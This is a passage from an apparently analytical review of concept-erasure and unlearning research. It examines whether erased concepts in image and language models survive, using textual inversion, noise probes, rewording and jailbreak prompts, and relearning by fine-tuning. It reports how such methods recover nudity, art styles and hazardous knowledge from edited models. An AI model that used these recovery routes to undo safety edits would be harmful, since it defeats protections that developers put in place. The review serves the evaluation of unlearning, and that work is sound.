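In the completion test, the original model runs the first five or ten of fifty denoising steps and the edited model runs the rest. STEREO resisted textual inversion, which is close to what its training defends against, but the erased object appeared in 21.2% of its pictures when the original model ran the first ten steps. With UCE, Van Gogh's style could return when the original model ran only the first five.

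The noise probe keeps the plain prompt but adds extra random noise after every denoising step, which pushes the picture off its normal path. Lu and colleagues tried 24 settings for each prompt and kept the picture that CLIP scored as closest to the concept. Ordinary sampling noise was enough to produce part of the effect. With the sampler they normally used, which adds no fresh noise between steps, the erased concepts appeared close to 0% of the time. With a standard sampler that does add noise, the concepts appeared in 13.0% of pictures for ESD-u, 16.9% for UCE and 20.4% for ESD-x. The noise probe also recovered a church in some cases where both kinds of input search had failed.

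Lu and colleagues also tracked how the models' pictures changed as the edit grew stronger. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the pictures moved steadily away from the original concept and often converged on one replacement. With ESD, they became more varied, like pictures the model makes without a prompt. This fits the two models of erasure, but ESD's training target starts from the prediction without a prompt, so one would expect varied pictures from it in any case. The tracking shows what the model draws for the prompt after each kind of edit, which is only indirect evidence about what the network still stores.

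### Resistance and damage

The methods that resisted these tests best also did the most harm to other concepts. After gradient ascent, the classifier recognised 52.2% of the pictures of other concepts, compared with 75.0% after UCE. Gradient ascent did this harm even though training was kept short to protect the rest of the model, at 10 steps for the garbage truck and the spaniel and 60 for the other erased concepts.

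General damage may explain some of the resistance, because a model that draws everything badly will also fail to draw the erased concept, but it can't explain all of it. The models edited by gradient ascent still drew other concepts recognisably about half the time, but the erased object appeared in at most 6.5% of their pictures in any test in the table.

The acceptable amount of harm to other concepts depends on the purpose of the erasure. Lu and colleagues ask whether a model that has lost Van Gogh's style should also lose some of Edvard Munch's. If the two styles share features inside the network, completely deleting one may be impossible without harming the other. Some of the apparent damage in the table could then result from thorough erasure, but the experiment can't distinguish that from clumsy editing.

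In the Rescorla-Wagner model, extinction in several rooms leaves less of an association than extinction in one, and there is some evidence that erasing a concept under many different prompts has a similar effect in image models. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) compares an existing erasure method with a version that erases each concept across varied contexts instead of through a single word. On models with ten celebrities erased, a noise test gave a recovery score of 39.63% for the original method and 14.94% for the varied one. The lower score could still mean broader suppression rather than deletion.

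### Whether the input supplies the concept

Inpainting shows how misleading a context test can be. Lu and colleagues hid the centre of images of the erased concept and had the edited model fill the gap. The classifier found the object in 61.7% to 69.1% of the results, depending on the erasure method, compared with 77.7% for the original model. Even gradient ascent, which resisted every other test, scored 61.7%.

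The hidden square measured 225 by 225 pixels in a picture of 512 by 512, so about 81% of the picture remained visible. The classifier was given the whole picture and could probably recognise a parachute from the visible part. The test lacks a comparison with pictures in which the square was left blank. If the classifier recognised 60% of those, we could learn almost nothing about the models from the inpainting figures.

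Lu and colleagues did limit their CLIP scores to the filled square, which is a better measure. The scores ranged from 22.7 for STEREO to 26.9 for UCE, compared with 29.5 for the original model. Gradient ascent scored 24.8, but this is weak evidence that it filled in the right object, because it scored 24.3 on plain prompts, when the classifier found the object in only 0.6% of its pictures. Some individual pictures are stronger evidence. For example, the task-vector model, which mostly resisted textual inversion, completed a recognisable version of *Starry Night*.

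The completion test has a milder form of the same problem, since the original model may have settled the picture's layout before the erased model started on it. But the half-finished picture can't account for the whole result, because the network that finishes it also matters. After ten steps from the original model, UCE produced the erased object 62.1% of the time and gradient ascent only 3.2%.

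The remaining 59 points may not all reflect surviving knowledge, because a model trained with gradient ascent differs from one that never learned the concept. Gradient ascent trains a model to make pictures of the concept unlikely. A model that had never seen a garbage truck would have no such bias against drawing one, and might do better with the same half-finished picture.

Textual inversion is especially open to this objection because people also use it to teach models new concepts. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) describes it as a way to "inject concepts from a few reference images". For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the learned embedding is 768 numbers, far too few to store the reference images, so the network must supply most of the detail. But that detail could come from what the network has learned about trucks, metal bins and streets, with the embedding specifying only how to combine them into a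 garbage truck.

*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) suggests that learned embeddings do add something. The researchers applied an adapted form of textual inversion to seven erasure methods, including ESD and UCE. On average, the share of pictures in which a classifier found the erased object rose from 9.9% to 57.9%. For art styles, people's average rating of how closely a picture matched the artist's real work rose from 1.31 to 3.7 on a five-point scale, which was higher than the score for the unedited model's imitations. For nudity, a detector counted about 100 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures, 26 after erasure and 171 with learned embeddings.

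An input that only bypassed the inhibition should restore the concept to roughly its original level. In both of these cases, the concept came back above that level. The embeddings may have carried information from the reference pictures, or they may have prompted the concept more strongly than the original words did. Either way, the amount recovered doesn't measure how much of the concept survived the edit.

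The objection is even stronger when researchers search for the starting noise. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, ran the denoising process backwards from a picture of an erased concept to find noise from which the edited model would recreate the picture. They succeeded for nine erasure methods and six concepts. They then measured how far this noise was from typical random noise, and divided that distance by the same measurement for noise recovered from unrelated photographs. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a high ratio would mean that the edit had made the concept unlikely. The highest ratio they found was 2.49, and many edited models scored about the same as the unedited one.

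Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that information about the concepts persists. But the starting noise contains 16,384 numbers, exactly as many as the compressed picture, so it could carry nearly the whole picture into the model. They also found many different starting points for the same picture, as one would expect if the process can reproduce almost any image. They define memory as the ability to generate a picture, whether it comes from training on that picture or from generalisation. Their results show memory in that sense, but they don't show that anything specific to the concept survived erasure.

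The noise probe largely avoids this problem, because random noise contains no information about French horns. Choosing the best of 24 pictures favours success, but a model that couldn't draw a French horn would be unlikely to produce one by luck in so few attempts. For UCE and ESD, this result deserves more weight than the much larger numbers from textual inversion. Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that added noise gives an erased concept some chance of returning, but the proof assumes that the model retains a trace of the concept, which is the point at issue.

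### A model that never saw the concept

A better control would be a model trained from scratch without the concept. Researchers would run the same search on this model and the edited one, with the same reference pictures and number of steps. If the search produced garbage trucks equally often in both, the input would be enough to explain the result. If it succeeded far more often in the edited model, the difference would indicate how much of the concept the edit had left behind.

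Neither Lu and colleagues nor Rusanovsky and colleagues tested such a model. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) note that recovery tests differ in how much information about the concept they supply. Their own test adds signals from the original model to the edited model's activations, and they acknowledge that the edited model might build the concept from those signals.

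Pham and colleagues ran the control on a small scale. They searched a large public image collection for four film characters and found many images of Sonic and Miles Morales, few or none of Gwen Stacy, and none of Spider-Man 2099. Textual inversion on Stable Diffusion worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099 than for the other two. They also trained two small models on handwritten digits, one with zeros and one without. Textual inversion was worse at producing a zero in the model trained without them.

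These results are evidence against the idea that a learned embedding can supply every concept, and the best available reason to think that recovery by textual inversion reveals something about the model. However, Pham and colleagues present them as example pictures without success rates, so we can't subtract the control's score from the 71.2% for UCE. A garbage truck may also be easier to assemble from familiar parts than a particular film character.

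A suitable model may already exist for Van Gogh. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes a text-to-image model trained only on photographs, which then learned artists' styles from a few examples and matched models trained on large amounts of art. This shows that a model can quickly acquire a convincing style without earlier exposure to paintings. The model learned the styles through an adapter, a small set of added weights, so the result doesn't show what textual inversion could do. Running textual inversion on the photograph-only model would be a useful next experiment.

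### Wording and context in language models

Language models also give different answers after unlearning depending on how someone asks. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) tested four models on facts from the Harry Potter books and about US senators. They used two unlearning methods: WHP, which trains the model to continue the forgotten text with generic words, and a method that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for changing other outputs.

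After gradient ascent, rewording the questions to appeal to authority raised recall by 5 to 17 percentage points in all eight comparisons. In Llama 3.1 8B, recall of Harry Potter facts rose from 16% to 33%. After WHP, the effect ranged from a fall of 5.3 points to a rise of 18.3. Testing with only the plain questions would have underestimated what most of these models could still produce.

Shah and colleagues then rewrote prompts to name more or fewer of the people, places and things connected with a fact. After WHP, adding names raised the proportion of factual answers from 0.11 to 0.69, and removing them lowered it from 0.74 to 0.12. After gradient ascent, adding names lowered the proportion from 0.13 to 0.04, and removing them raised it from 0.37 to 0.62. They take this as evidence that WHP leaves the route to a fact intact, while gradient ascent disrupts it and comes closer to real erasure.

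The gradient-ascent result fits suppression at least as well. Ren and colleagues argue that gradient ascent teaches a model to treat forgotten material as a signal to answer badly. More names in the prompt would then trigger more bad answers, and a vaguer prompt would avoid the trigger. If removing a few names raises factual answers to 0.62, a good deal of knowledge has presumably survived.

Both interpretations assume that the rewrites changed only the wording, but they also changed the content. In one example, a sentence about Hermione casting a spell became one that named the spell, her companions, the place and the battle. The AI judges were told to assess what share of a response was verifiable, so a model could score well by repeating facts from the prompt. After gradient ascent, appeals to authority raised recall while deliberately adding names lowered it, which is puzzling because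 the appeals to authority tended to name more connected people and things.

Comparison with the unedited model helps show how much a clue contributes. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) took a model that answers questions about pictures and made it forget three celebrities. They then tested four ways of asking it to identify photographs of them. The clues described the person without giving the name, for instance as a veteran football coach. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the methods, converted from the paper's forgetting scores. SimNPO is a variant of NPO, RAZOR and HFRU change only the part of the network that processes images, and SLUG changes selected weights.

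| Method | Open question | Reworded question | Yes-or-no question | Open question with a clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 83.0% | 98.0% | 89.7% |
| RMU | 46.0% | 2.0% | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| SLUG | 4.3% | 25.3% | 88.7% | 32.7% |
| RAZOR | 6.0% | 7.0% | 93.0% | 15.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.3% | 0.3% | 84.7% | 0.7% |
| HFRU | 0.3% | 0.3% | 4.0% | 0.3% |

A clue raised the unedited model's score by 12 points, so it must have helped with the task itself. That help alone might explain RAZOR's 9-point gain. The gains of 33 points for RMU and 28 for SLUG are harder to explain this way, although the unedited model had less room to improve. Asking the same questions with the clue but no photograph would show how much the clue reveals about the answers.

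The yes-or-no scores are weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than they look, because guessing would give about 50% and a model inclined to say yes would do better still. SimNPO's model got 84.7% right for the people it should have forgotten and only 46.6% for those it should have kept, which is strange if the score measures recognition. HFRU's low scores are more impressive because its model still identified the other celebrities more than 99% of the time.

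Rewording a question can also make erasure look more thorough than it is. RMU's score fell from 46.0% to 2.0% with the new wording, but its score for people whose information it should have kept also fell, from 40.6% to 4.1%. The new wording seems to have disrupted the model's answers in general.

Models can sometimes answer correctly without retrieving the erased fact. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) finds that a model can infer a seemingly erased fact from related facts, and that even facts it holds with low confidence help. This counts as failed unlearning for a developer trying to keep the fact secret, but a test of whether erasure deleted the fact has to rule out inference as an explanation for the correct answer.

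### Rediscovering an unlearned algorithm

Inference matters even more when the erased content is a method a good programmer could work out. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made three language models unlearn 20 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths. They used reinforcement learning to reward readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. When asked directly, the models then withheld the algorithm 90% to 96% of the time on average.

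Next, the models had to write programs for problems that require the algorithm's speed. They could run code and revise failed attempts. Some prompts gave no hint, some gave a general hint, and some explained the algorithm step by step in ordinary language. The table shows the average success rates.

| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
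| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

The step-by-step results are weak evidence about whether a model still remembers the algorithm, because the prompt contains it. With the same hint, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 0.8% of the problems for one algorithm before unlearning it and 37.5% after. The original model barely had this ability, so the unlearned model can't have been recovering it.

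Success without a hint is more ambiguous. Gemma solved 88.3% of the Dijkstra problems, but it may have either worked the method out or retrieved what unlearning had failed to remove. It still revealed something about the algorithm on about a quarter of direct questions. Without a hint, all three models failed every time on nine algorithms, mostly the harder ones. This would be expected if the models were rederiving the algorithms, but simple algorithms probably also appear more often in training data and may be harder to erase. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning may leave knowledge behind and that they had no retrained model for comparison. As models get better at reasoning, rederivation will explain more of these successes, and the test will become less useful for detecting retained knowledge.

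Failure doesn't show deletion either, because being unable to write a name can be enough to make stored knowledge hard to use. Zhao and colleagues also tested four models that had not been through unlearning, blocking them from writing the algorithms' names. The weights were unchanged, so everything the models had learned was still there. Their average success rate still fell by 23 points, with large drops for some of the algorithms that models never recovered after unlearning.

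Some unlearned language models also resist every prompt that researchers try and still regain the lost material after brief retraining.

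## Tests that retrain the model on the erased concept

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to make the open language model Yi-6B unlearn scientific abstracts and code samples. After 100 successive unlearning requests, its accuracy on this material had fallen from 78.9% to zero. Rewording the inputs, adding a jailbreak prompt and showing the model five examples of the material never raised accuracy above 0.03%. Storing the weights at lower precision did not restore it either. Brief fine-tuning then brought accuracy back to 78.2%.

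Anyone who tested the model only with prompts would have concluded that the material was gone. But the recovery doesn't prove that the model still had it, because training on erased material can also teach it again. A relearning test has to distinguish what the model kept from what it learned from the new training.

### Savings

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trace the idea of savings to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who reported in 1885 that people relearn seemingly forgotten material faster than they first learned it. For a model, we can define

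savings = 1 − N(unlearned) / N(never trained)

where N is the amount of training a model needs to reach a fixed score. Suppose an unlearned image model needs 40 steps of fine-tuning before 70% of its pictures show a recognisable garbage truck, and a model that never saw a garbage truck needs 200. Savings is then 1 − 40/200, or 0.8. If the other model also needs only 40 steps, savings is zero, and the speed of relearning is no evidence that anything survived. If it needs 25, savings is −0.6. The edited model is then harder to teach than one that never learned, which suggests that the edit added an obstacle. An obstacle can also hide savings, because a model may keep half of what it knew and still relearn slowly.

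The result also depends on the target score. In the Rescorla-Wagner example, the light kept a strength of 0.49 after extinction. Suppose food returns and only the light's strength changes, closing 30% of the remaining gap on each trial. The light needs eight trials to reach 0.97, compared with ten for a new light, so savings is 0.2. With a target of 0.6, it needs one trial instead of three, and savings is 0.67. About half of the association survived in both cases, so savings can show that some of it is left, but not how much.

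Most relearning experiments report only N(unlearned). Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, consider "the lack of a reliable baseline for comparison" the main problem with measuring relearning time. A baseline matters because large models learn new things quickly. The photograph-only model in *Opt-In Art* quickly learned painters' styles, and an edited model that relearns Van Gogh's style from a few pictures may also be learning it from scratch.

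In *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) would accept a clearly stated proxy for the retrained reference model when full retraining takes too much compute.

### A controlled test with speech models

Plantinga and colleagues ran the full comparison, although their models forgot through ordinary training instead of deliberate erasure. They wanted to explain why Korean-born adoptees who grew up in Sweden and the Netherlands relearn the sounds of Korean faster than people who never heard it, even though they remember none of the language.

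The experiment imitated adoption with speech-recognition models. In the main example, a model was trained on German and then switched abruptly to French. To measure how well it could still process German, Plantinga and colleagues connected its encoder, the part that processes sound, to the text-writing part of a model that could transcribe German. After 4,000 updates in French, this combination predicted the next piece of German text correctly 25.9% of the time. It scored 25.4% with shuffled inputs in place of the audio, so it was effectively guessing from the preceding text. By the end of training, the model was as good at French as one trained only on French.

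When the model trained on German again, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that knew only French. Early experience of any other language might have produced this advantage, so a second control group trained on English before French. This was a demanding comparison because English and German are related, but the German-first models still needed 12.8% fewer steps.

Plantinga and colleagues also tested which layers the savings came from. They swapped groups of layers between German-first and French-only models, briefly trained the combined models on French, and repeated the relearning. The German-first advantage was smallest when they swapped the earliest layers, which process sound before the model identifies speech sounds. They write in the abstract that the advantage disappeared after this swap, but in the detailed results they report only that the gap was smallest.

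Training recipes usually shrink the updates towards the end, which could have kept later training from overwriting what the model learned early. Plantinga and colleagues left that step out, so it can't explain the savings. The savings were still modest, since a model that had lost all usable German had to repeat about six-sevenths of the training to relearn it. The model seems to have kept a way of processing sound more than knowledge of German words.

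Similarly, an image model might relearn Van Gogh quickly because it still represents thick brushstrokes, which it also needs for other artists. The equivalent of the English-first control would be a model trained on other painters but not on Van Gogh. The photograph-only model is a less exact control, because the erased model could learn Van Gogh faster than it does just from knowing about paintings in general.

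### Bringing back objects and styles

In *Erased or Dormant?* (2025), Liu and Zhang used ESD and UCE to erase ten objects and five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then retrained the edited models in two ways. One was DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image model a new subject from a few pictures by linking them to a rare word. Liu and Zhang ran it for 500 steps. The other was a reversed form of ESD, which ran for about 200 steps and trained the model to match

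ε(x,c*) + γ[ε(x,c) − ε(x,∅)]

where c is the erased concept, such as "church", c* is a broader one, such as "building", and γ sets the strength. ESD subtracts the bracket, and this version adds it. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the objects.

| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
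| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Liu and Zhang's discussion gives 59.03% for UCE after reversed ESD, but their ten individual results average 48.8%.

Liu and Zhang conclude that both methods suppress concepts without eliminating them. They may well be right, but both kinds of retraining could have taught the concepts again, which is what DreamBooth is designed to do. In the formula for reversed ESD, the predictions appear to come from a model other than the edited one, presumably the original. If so, the edited model was trained on the original's predictions, and the same training might have worked just as well on a model that had never been trained on images of churches. Liu and Zhang elsewhere describe the signal as coming from within the erased model. That is hard to reconcile with the results for ESD, since an ESD-edited model moves away from the concept when prompted with its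 name, and amplifying that response should move it further away.

Some results also look more like teaching the model the concept again than recovering what it had kept. On prompts for Van Gogh, the CLIP score was 0.189 for the original model, 0.055 after ESD and 0.492 after DreamBooth, well above the original level, as with some of the learned embeddings. In another case, retraining with DreamBooth reduced the erased concept, lowering the share of pictures with recognisable golf balls from 68.5% after UCE to 15.0%.

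Bringing back the cassette player took less than seven minutes on one graphics card with either method. This is a problem for a developer who wants to publish a model's weights, whether the retraining recovers the concept or teaches it again. We can't tell which one happened, because Liu and Zhang did not retrain a model that had never learned the concepts.

Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, tested a wider range of methods, also without this control. They started with a few pictures of the erased concept and, like Rusanovsky and colleagues, ran the denoising process backwards to find noise for each one. Mixing the noise from pairs of pictures gave them more examples. They then trained a small adapter on the result. Their recovery score is

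(score after retraining − score after erasure) / (original score − score after erasure)

so 100% means that the concept came back completely. The last column of the table shows FID, a measure of how far a model's pictures are from real ones, for the models with nudity erased. The original model's FID was 17.0, and higher is worse.

| Method | Nudity | Parachute | Church | Garbage truck | FID after erasing nudity |
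|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 60.2% | 80.9% | 72.1% | 49.0% | 18.1 |
| SPM | 57.8% | 64.9% | 75.0% | 20.8% | 17.5 |
| FMN | 41.5% | 91.7% | 75.0% | 48.2% | 16.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 18.4% | 4.1% | 18.0% | 8.0% | 19.2 |
| SalUn | 7.9% | 84.8% | 62.2% | 51.0% | 33.5 |
| EraseDiff | 7.0% | 52.1% | 51.1% | 17.0% | over 230 |
| SH | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 129.3 |

Polowczyk and colleagues take quick recovery as a sign of "short-term" forgetting, in which the model has lost only its access to the concept, and slow recovery as a sign of "long-term" forgetting, in which something else has replaced the concept. The table shows that these labels can't describe a method across all concepts, because retraining after SalUn restored almost none of the model's ability to generate nudity but most of its ability to generate parachutes.

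Low recovery has several possible causes. EraseDiff and SH damaged the model so badly that it had trouble generating any image. With AdvUnlearn, the model still produced good images but recovered little of the concept, which Polowczyk and colleagues take as evidence of overwriting. But they also describe AdvUnlearn as a method that trains the text encoder. If it leaves the denoising network unchanged, everything that network had learned about parachutes is still there, and the retraining failed to reconnect it to the word "parachute".

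Their best evidence for surviving knowledge comes from a test in which the model produced details that the retraining pictures didn't show. After erasing nudity with ESD, they retrained the model only on pictures of nude women and then asked for pictures of nude men. A detector found exposed male genitals 22 times in 100 images, compared with once before retraining and 24 times in the original model. Retraining on pictures of nude men also brought back female anatomy. The retraining pictures couldn't have supplied these details, so the model must have kept them or been able to infer them from other knowledge it retained.

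### Recovering text that the retraining leaves out

Language models allow a stricter version of this test, because researchers can search the retraining text for the answer and remove it. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), Hu, Fu and colleagues made a small model unlearn facts about ten invented authors. For each author, they picked one book to test and retrained the model on material that never mentioned it. One invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, wrote "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". The unlearned model gave the second book's title as "Tensor Law", but after retraining on questions that mentioned only the first book, it correctly answered "Le Petit Sultan".

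They did the same with Harry Potter. After a model had unlearned the books, it named "Emily" as the character who campaigns for house-elves' rights. Retraining it on excerpts without the words "Hermione" or "Granger" brought back "Hermione Granger". In both experiments, the missing name returned more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning. In the experiment about authors, the name also returned less often when retraining went beyond 40 steps.

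Another experiment tested memory of exact wording, which is even harder to infer from related facts. Hu and colleagues made a model memorise part of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then used several methods to unlearn it. They retrained the model on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione written by another AI model, with no text from the excerpt. Given the first half of a passage, the retrained model continued it significantly more like the original than the unlearned model had, especially when the unlearning method was gradient ascent or NPO. The model could not have worked out the novel's wording from facts about its characters, so some of the memorised text must have survived. Hu and colleagues also found that retraining could reverse much of the unlearning of hazardous knowledge.

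They attribute these results to associations between words. Unlearning makes each word in a passage less likely, but it may leave the link from one word to the next intact. To test this, they had a model memorise lists of names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", and then unlearn the lists. They retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". With seven copies of the pair in the original lists, "Anthony Mark" came back in 100% of tests after 17 steps. With three copies it came back in 23%, and with one copy it never did.

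The type of retraining text also made a large difference, and including the word "Anthony" was apparently not enough to restore the pair. English text ending in "Anthony" restored it every time, but Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so in only 9% of tests, no more often than gibberish. Lists of women's names, which did not contain "Anthony", restored it in 20%.

### Shared topic or shared wording

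Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that the form of the retraining text matters most to how much a model recovers. On an earlier benchmark, BLUR, retraining had restored more when its topic was closer to the forgotten material. Yoon and colleagues point out that BLUR's datasets differed in size and each model went through its dataset once, so models with larger datasets got more training. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a single measurement can miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of training steps and took the best score for each, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared.

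They then compared topic and form directly, using the same collection of invented authors as Hu and colleagues. The test questions gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. The same-topic retraining set asked other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The same-form set asked for the full names of different authors. To measure similarity of form, they counted the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, divided by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from 1. The same-form set scored 0.4513 against the test questions, and the same-topic set scored 0.2349.

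With all three unlearning methods tested, retraining on name questions about other authors restored more of the forgotten names than retraining on questions about the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the forgotten authors restored nothing, even though they contained the names the model had to produce. Name questions about other authors brought the forgotten names back after a few updates. This is strong evidence that the names had survived, because the retraining text didn't contain them or anything that could have revealed them.

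Yoon and colleagues found a likely reason in the answers, which nearly all begin with words like "The full name of the author is". Unlearning lowered the probability of this stock phrase much more than that of the name that follows. Retraining on other authors restored the phrase, and the model then produced the name again. The pattern resembles the shared shift that Palit and colleagues found in accidental forgetting.

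The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of form, because the two sets of name questions also ask for the same kind of fact. A further experiment helps separate the two. Yoon and colleagues reworded the questions in the forget set in many ways before unlearning, which reduced their similarity to the retraining questions to 0.2241. The questions still asked for names, but after 50 steps of unlearning, retraining no longer brought back the forgotten names. The model also kept more of the knowledge it was meant to keep.

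This result doesn't establish deletion. The retraining questions had worked earlier because they matched the stock phrasing, and rewording the forget set removed that match. A fair test of the improved method would use retraining text as varied as the new forget set. Varying the form of the forget set does make unlearning suppress the names about as much as the stock phrases, which is closer to what a developer wants.

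### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger turned the idea of leaving out the answer into a general test. They begin with a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. Unlearning has removed this fact if the final weights would be no different, apart from chance, had the true answer been 1949. In symbols, the condition is

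I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the trained model's weights, U is the unlearning procedure, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so researchers estimate it by experiment. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another and make the model unlearn all of them. They then retrain it on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. If unlearning only suppressed the facts as a class, retraining on some of them should bring back the rest. If it removed them, the model should do no better than guessing on the facts it wasn't retrained on.

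This design gives stronger evidence than relearning speed because the retraining can't teach the answers being tested, so researchers can retrain for as long as they like. It also serves the same purpose in a deep network as the random items in the linear derivation, where an item can improve without practice only if some of it remains in the weights.

Deeb and Roger tested Llama 3 8B on four sets of facts. The model had learned three of them in its original training: the years of historical events, facts from a general-knowledge exam, and facts from a filtered benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The fourth was random birthdays for invented people, which Deeb and Roger taught the model. The unlearning methods were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient ascent with ordinary training on a retain set. After retraining the unlearned model, they divided its accuracy on the held-out facts by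 the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

For facts from the original training, this ratio was at least 88% with every method. The figure slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing alone would get about a quarter of the four-option questions right. If the original model scored 80% and the unlearned one recovered to 70.4%, the ratio would be 88%, but the recovered model's lead over guessing would be only 83% of the original's. Even so, most of the knowledge had survived. Stronger unlearning made little difference. Even when RMU had reduced accuracy on material the model was supposed to retain to 25%, retraining restored most of the historical dates.

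The birthdays gave a different result. Recovery was high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. Guessing alone would give about 25% if the original model answered nearly every question correctly, so little of the knowledge seems to have survived. These two cases are among the best candidates for deletion in the relearning experiments. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are learned more superficially and are easier to reverse than facts from the original training. Benchmarks built on invented people may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for real people.

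Two checks support the method. In the first, a model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out ones after the same retraining, so the retraining taught it little about them. The other datasets had no such control, and there the argument relies on the facts being independent. The second check showed that the test can detect suppression where it is known to exist. Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning only on the second half, so the layers that stored the facts were intact. Unlearning reduced accuracy to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays quickly raised it to 83%.

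The test could still miss suppression that hides each fact separately, because recovering one fact would not recover the others. It also doesn't work for an ability such as programming, which can't be divided into independent facts. Van Gogh's style can't be divided that way either, because a model that relearns his wheat fields also learns something about his cypresses. For image models, the faces of unrelated people would be more suitable. Researchers could erase twenty faces, retrain the model on sixteen of them and see whether it could draw the other four.

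### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu and colleagues classify unlearning by whether brief retraining restores the forgotten material and whether unlearning also harms the model's other abilities. They call forgetting "catastrophic" if accuracy on the retain set collapses along with accuracy on the forget set. The table gives an example of each combination in Yi-6B, with accuracy for the original, unlearned and relearned models.

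| Type of forgetting | Unlearning procedure | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, non-catastrophic | One request; gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs | 78.9% → 71.0% → about 77% | 65.5% → 58.5% → about 65% |
| Reversible, catastrophic | 100 requests; gradient ascent | 78.9% → 9.1% → 80.0% | 65.5% → 6.2% → 65.0% |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | 100 requests; gradient ascent with a learning rate six times higher | 78.9% → 0.0% → 2.1% | 65.5% → 0.0% → 1.8% |
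| Irreversible, non-catastrophic | 50 requests; gradient ascent limited to influential weights | 78.9% → 37.8% → 46.9% | 65.5% → 55.9% → 58.3% |

A single unlearning request was always easy to reverse. Retraining for one pass on the forget set brought accuracy back to about 77% across six methods. Some methods had barely lowered it, and NPO's lightest setting left it at 76.2%. Xu and colleagues report only 2% to 5% damage to the retain set, but their figures for plain gradient ascent show drops of 11.5 to 16 points.

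The results for 100 requests show that a model's poor performance is not a reliable measure of erasure. With the lower learning rate, gradient ascent left a model that could do almost nothing, but retraining repaired it. With the higher rate, the model performed about as badly, and retraining did not repair it. The prompts at the start of this section failed on a repairable model that had lost most of its abilities, so they are weak evidence of how prompts would perform on a model that still works.

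Recovery in these experiments is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than in Deeb and Roger's. The forget set consists of abstracts and code, and a model can predict much of an abstract from general knowledge of English and science. A model that had never seen these abstracts would presumably do quite well on them. Only accuracy above that level would show that the forgotten texts had left something behind, and Xu and colleagues did not train such a model for comparison. Retraining on the retain set alone raised accuracy on the forget set from zero to 75.9%, which could mean that hidden memories of the texts came back or only that the model recovered its general ability to predict text.

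In several cases, the model scored higher after relearning than it had originally, reaching as much as 83.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning strengthens useful features. A simpler explanation is that the model had been trained on the same texts one more time.

The last row of the table is the combination developers want, and Xu and colleagues call it only "seemingly" irreversible. It came from WAGLE, a technique that limits unlearning to the weights that most influence the forget set. Two other models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, behaved similarly. But Xu and colleagues made the relearning test easier to pass in these cases by using only half of the retain set or unrelated text.

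Xu and colleagues' other results show how much the choice of retraining data matters. The model that plain gradient ascent had reduced to zero accuracy recovered fully with the right data, but it reached only 45.2% when retrained on a retain-set sample 60% as large as the forget set. The WAGLE model reached about the same accuracy with half of the retain set. The WAGLE model may be harder to restore, since training on unrelated text raised its accuracy only from 27.8% to 31.5%, while the gradient-ascent model gained more than 65 points. But they never retrained the WAGLE model on any of the forget set, a tenth of which was enough to bring the gradient-ascent model back to 67.3%.

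## Tests that alter the weights without showing the concept

Retraining a model on an erased concept can teach it the concept again. Tests can avoid this by training the model on something else. If a model produces guns again after training only on photographs of a dog, the photographs can't have taught it what a gun looks like, so it must have kept that information through erasure. This inference is weaker when the new training material resembles the erased concept. Reinstatement and spontaneous recovery in animals support a similar inference, because fear returns without any new pairing of tone and shock.

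### Erasing guns and training on a dog

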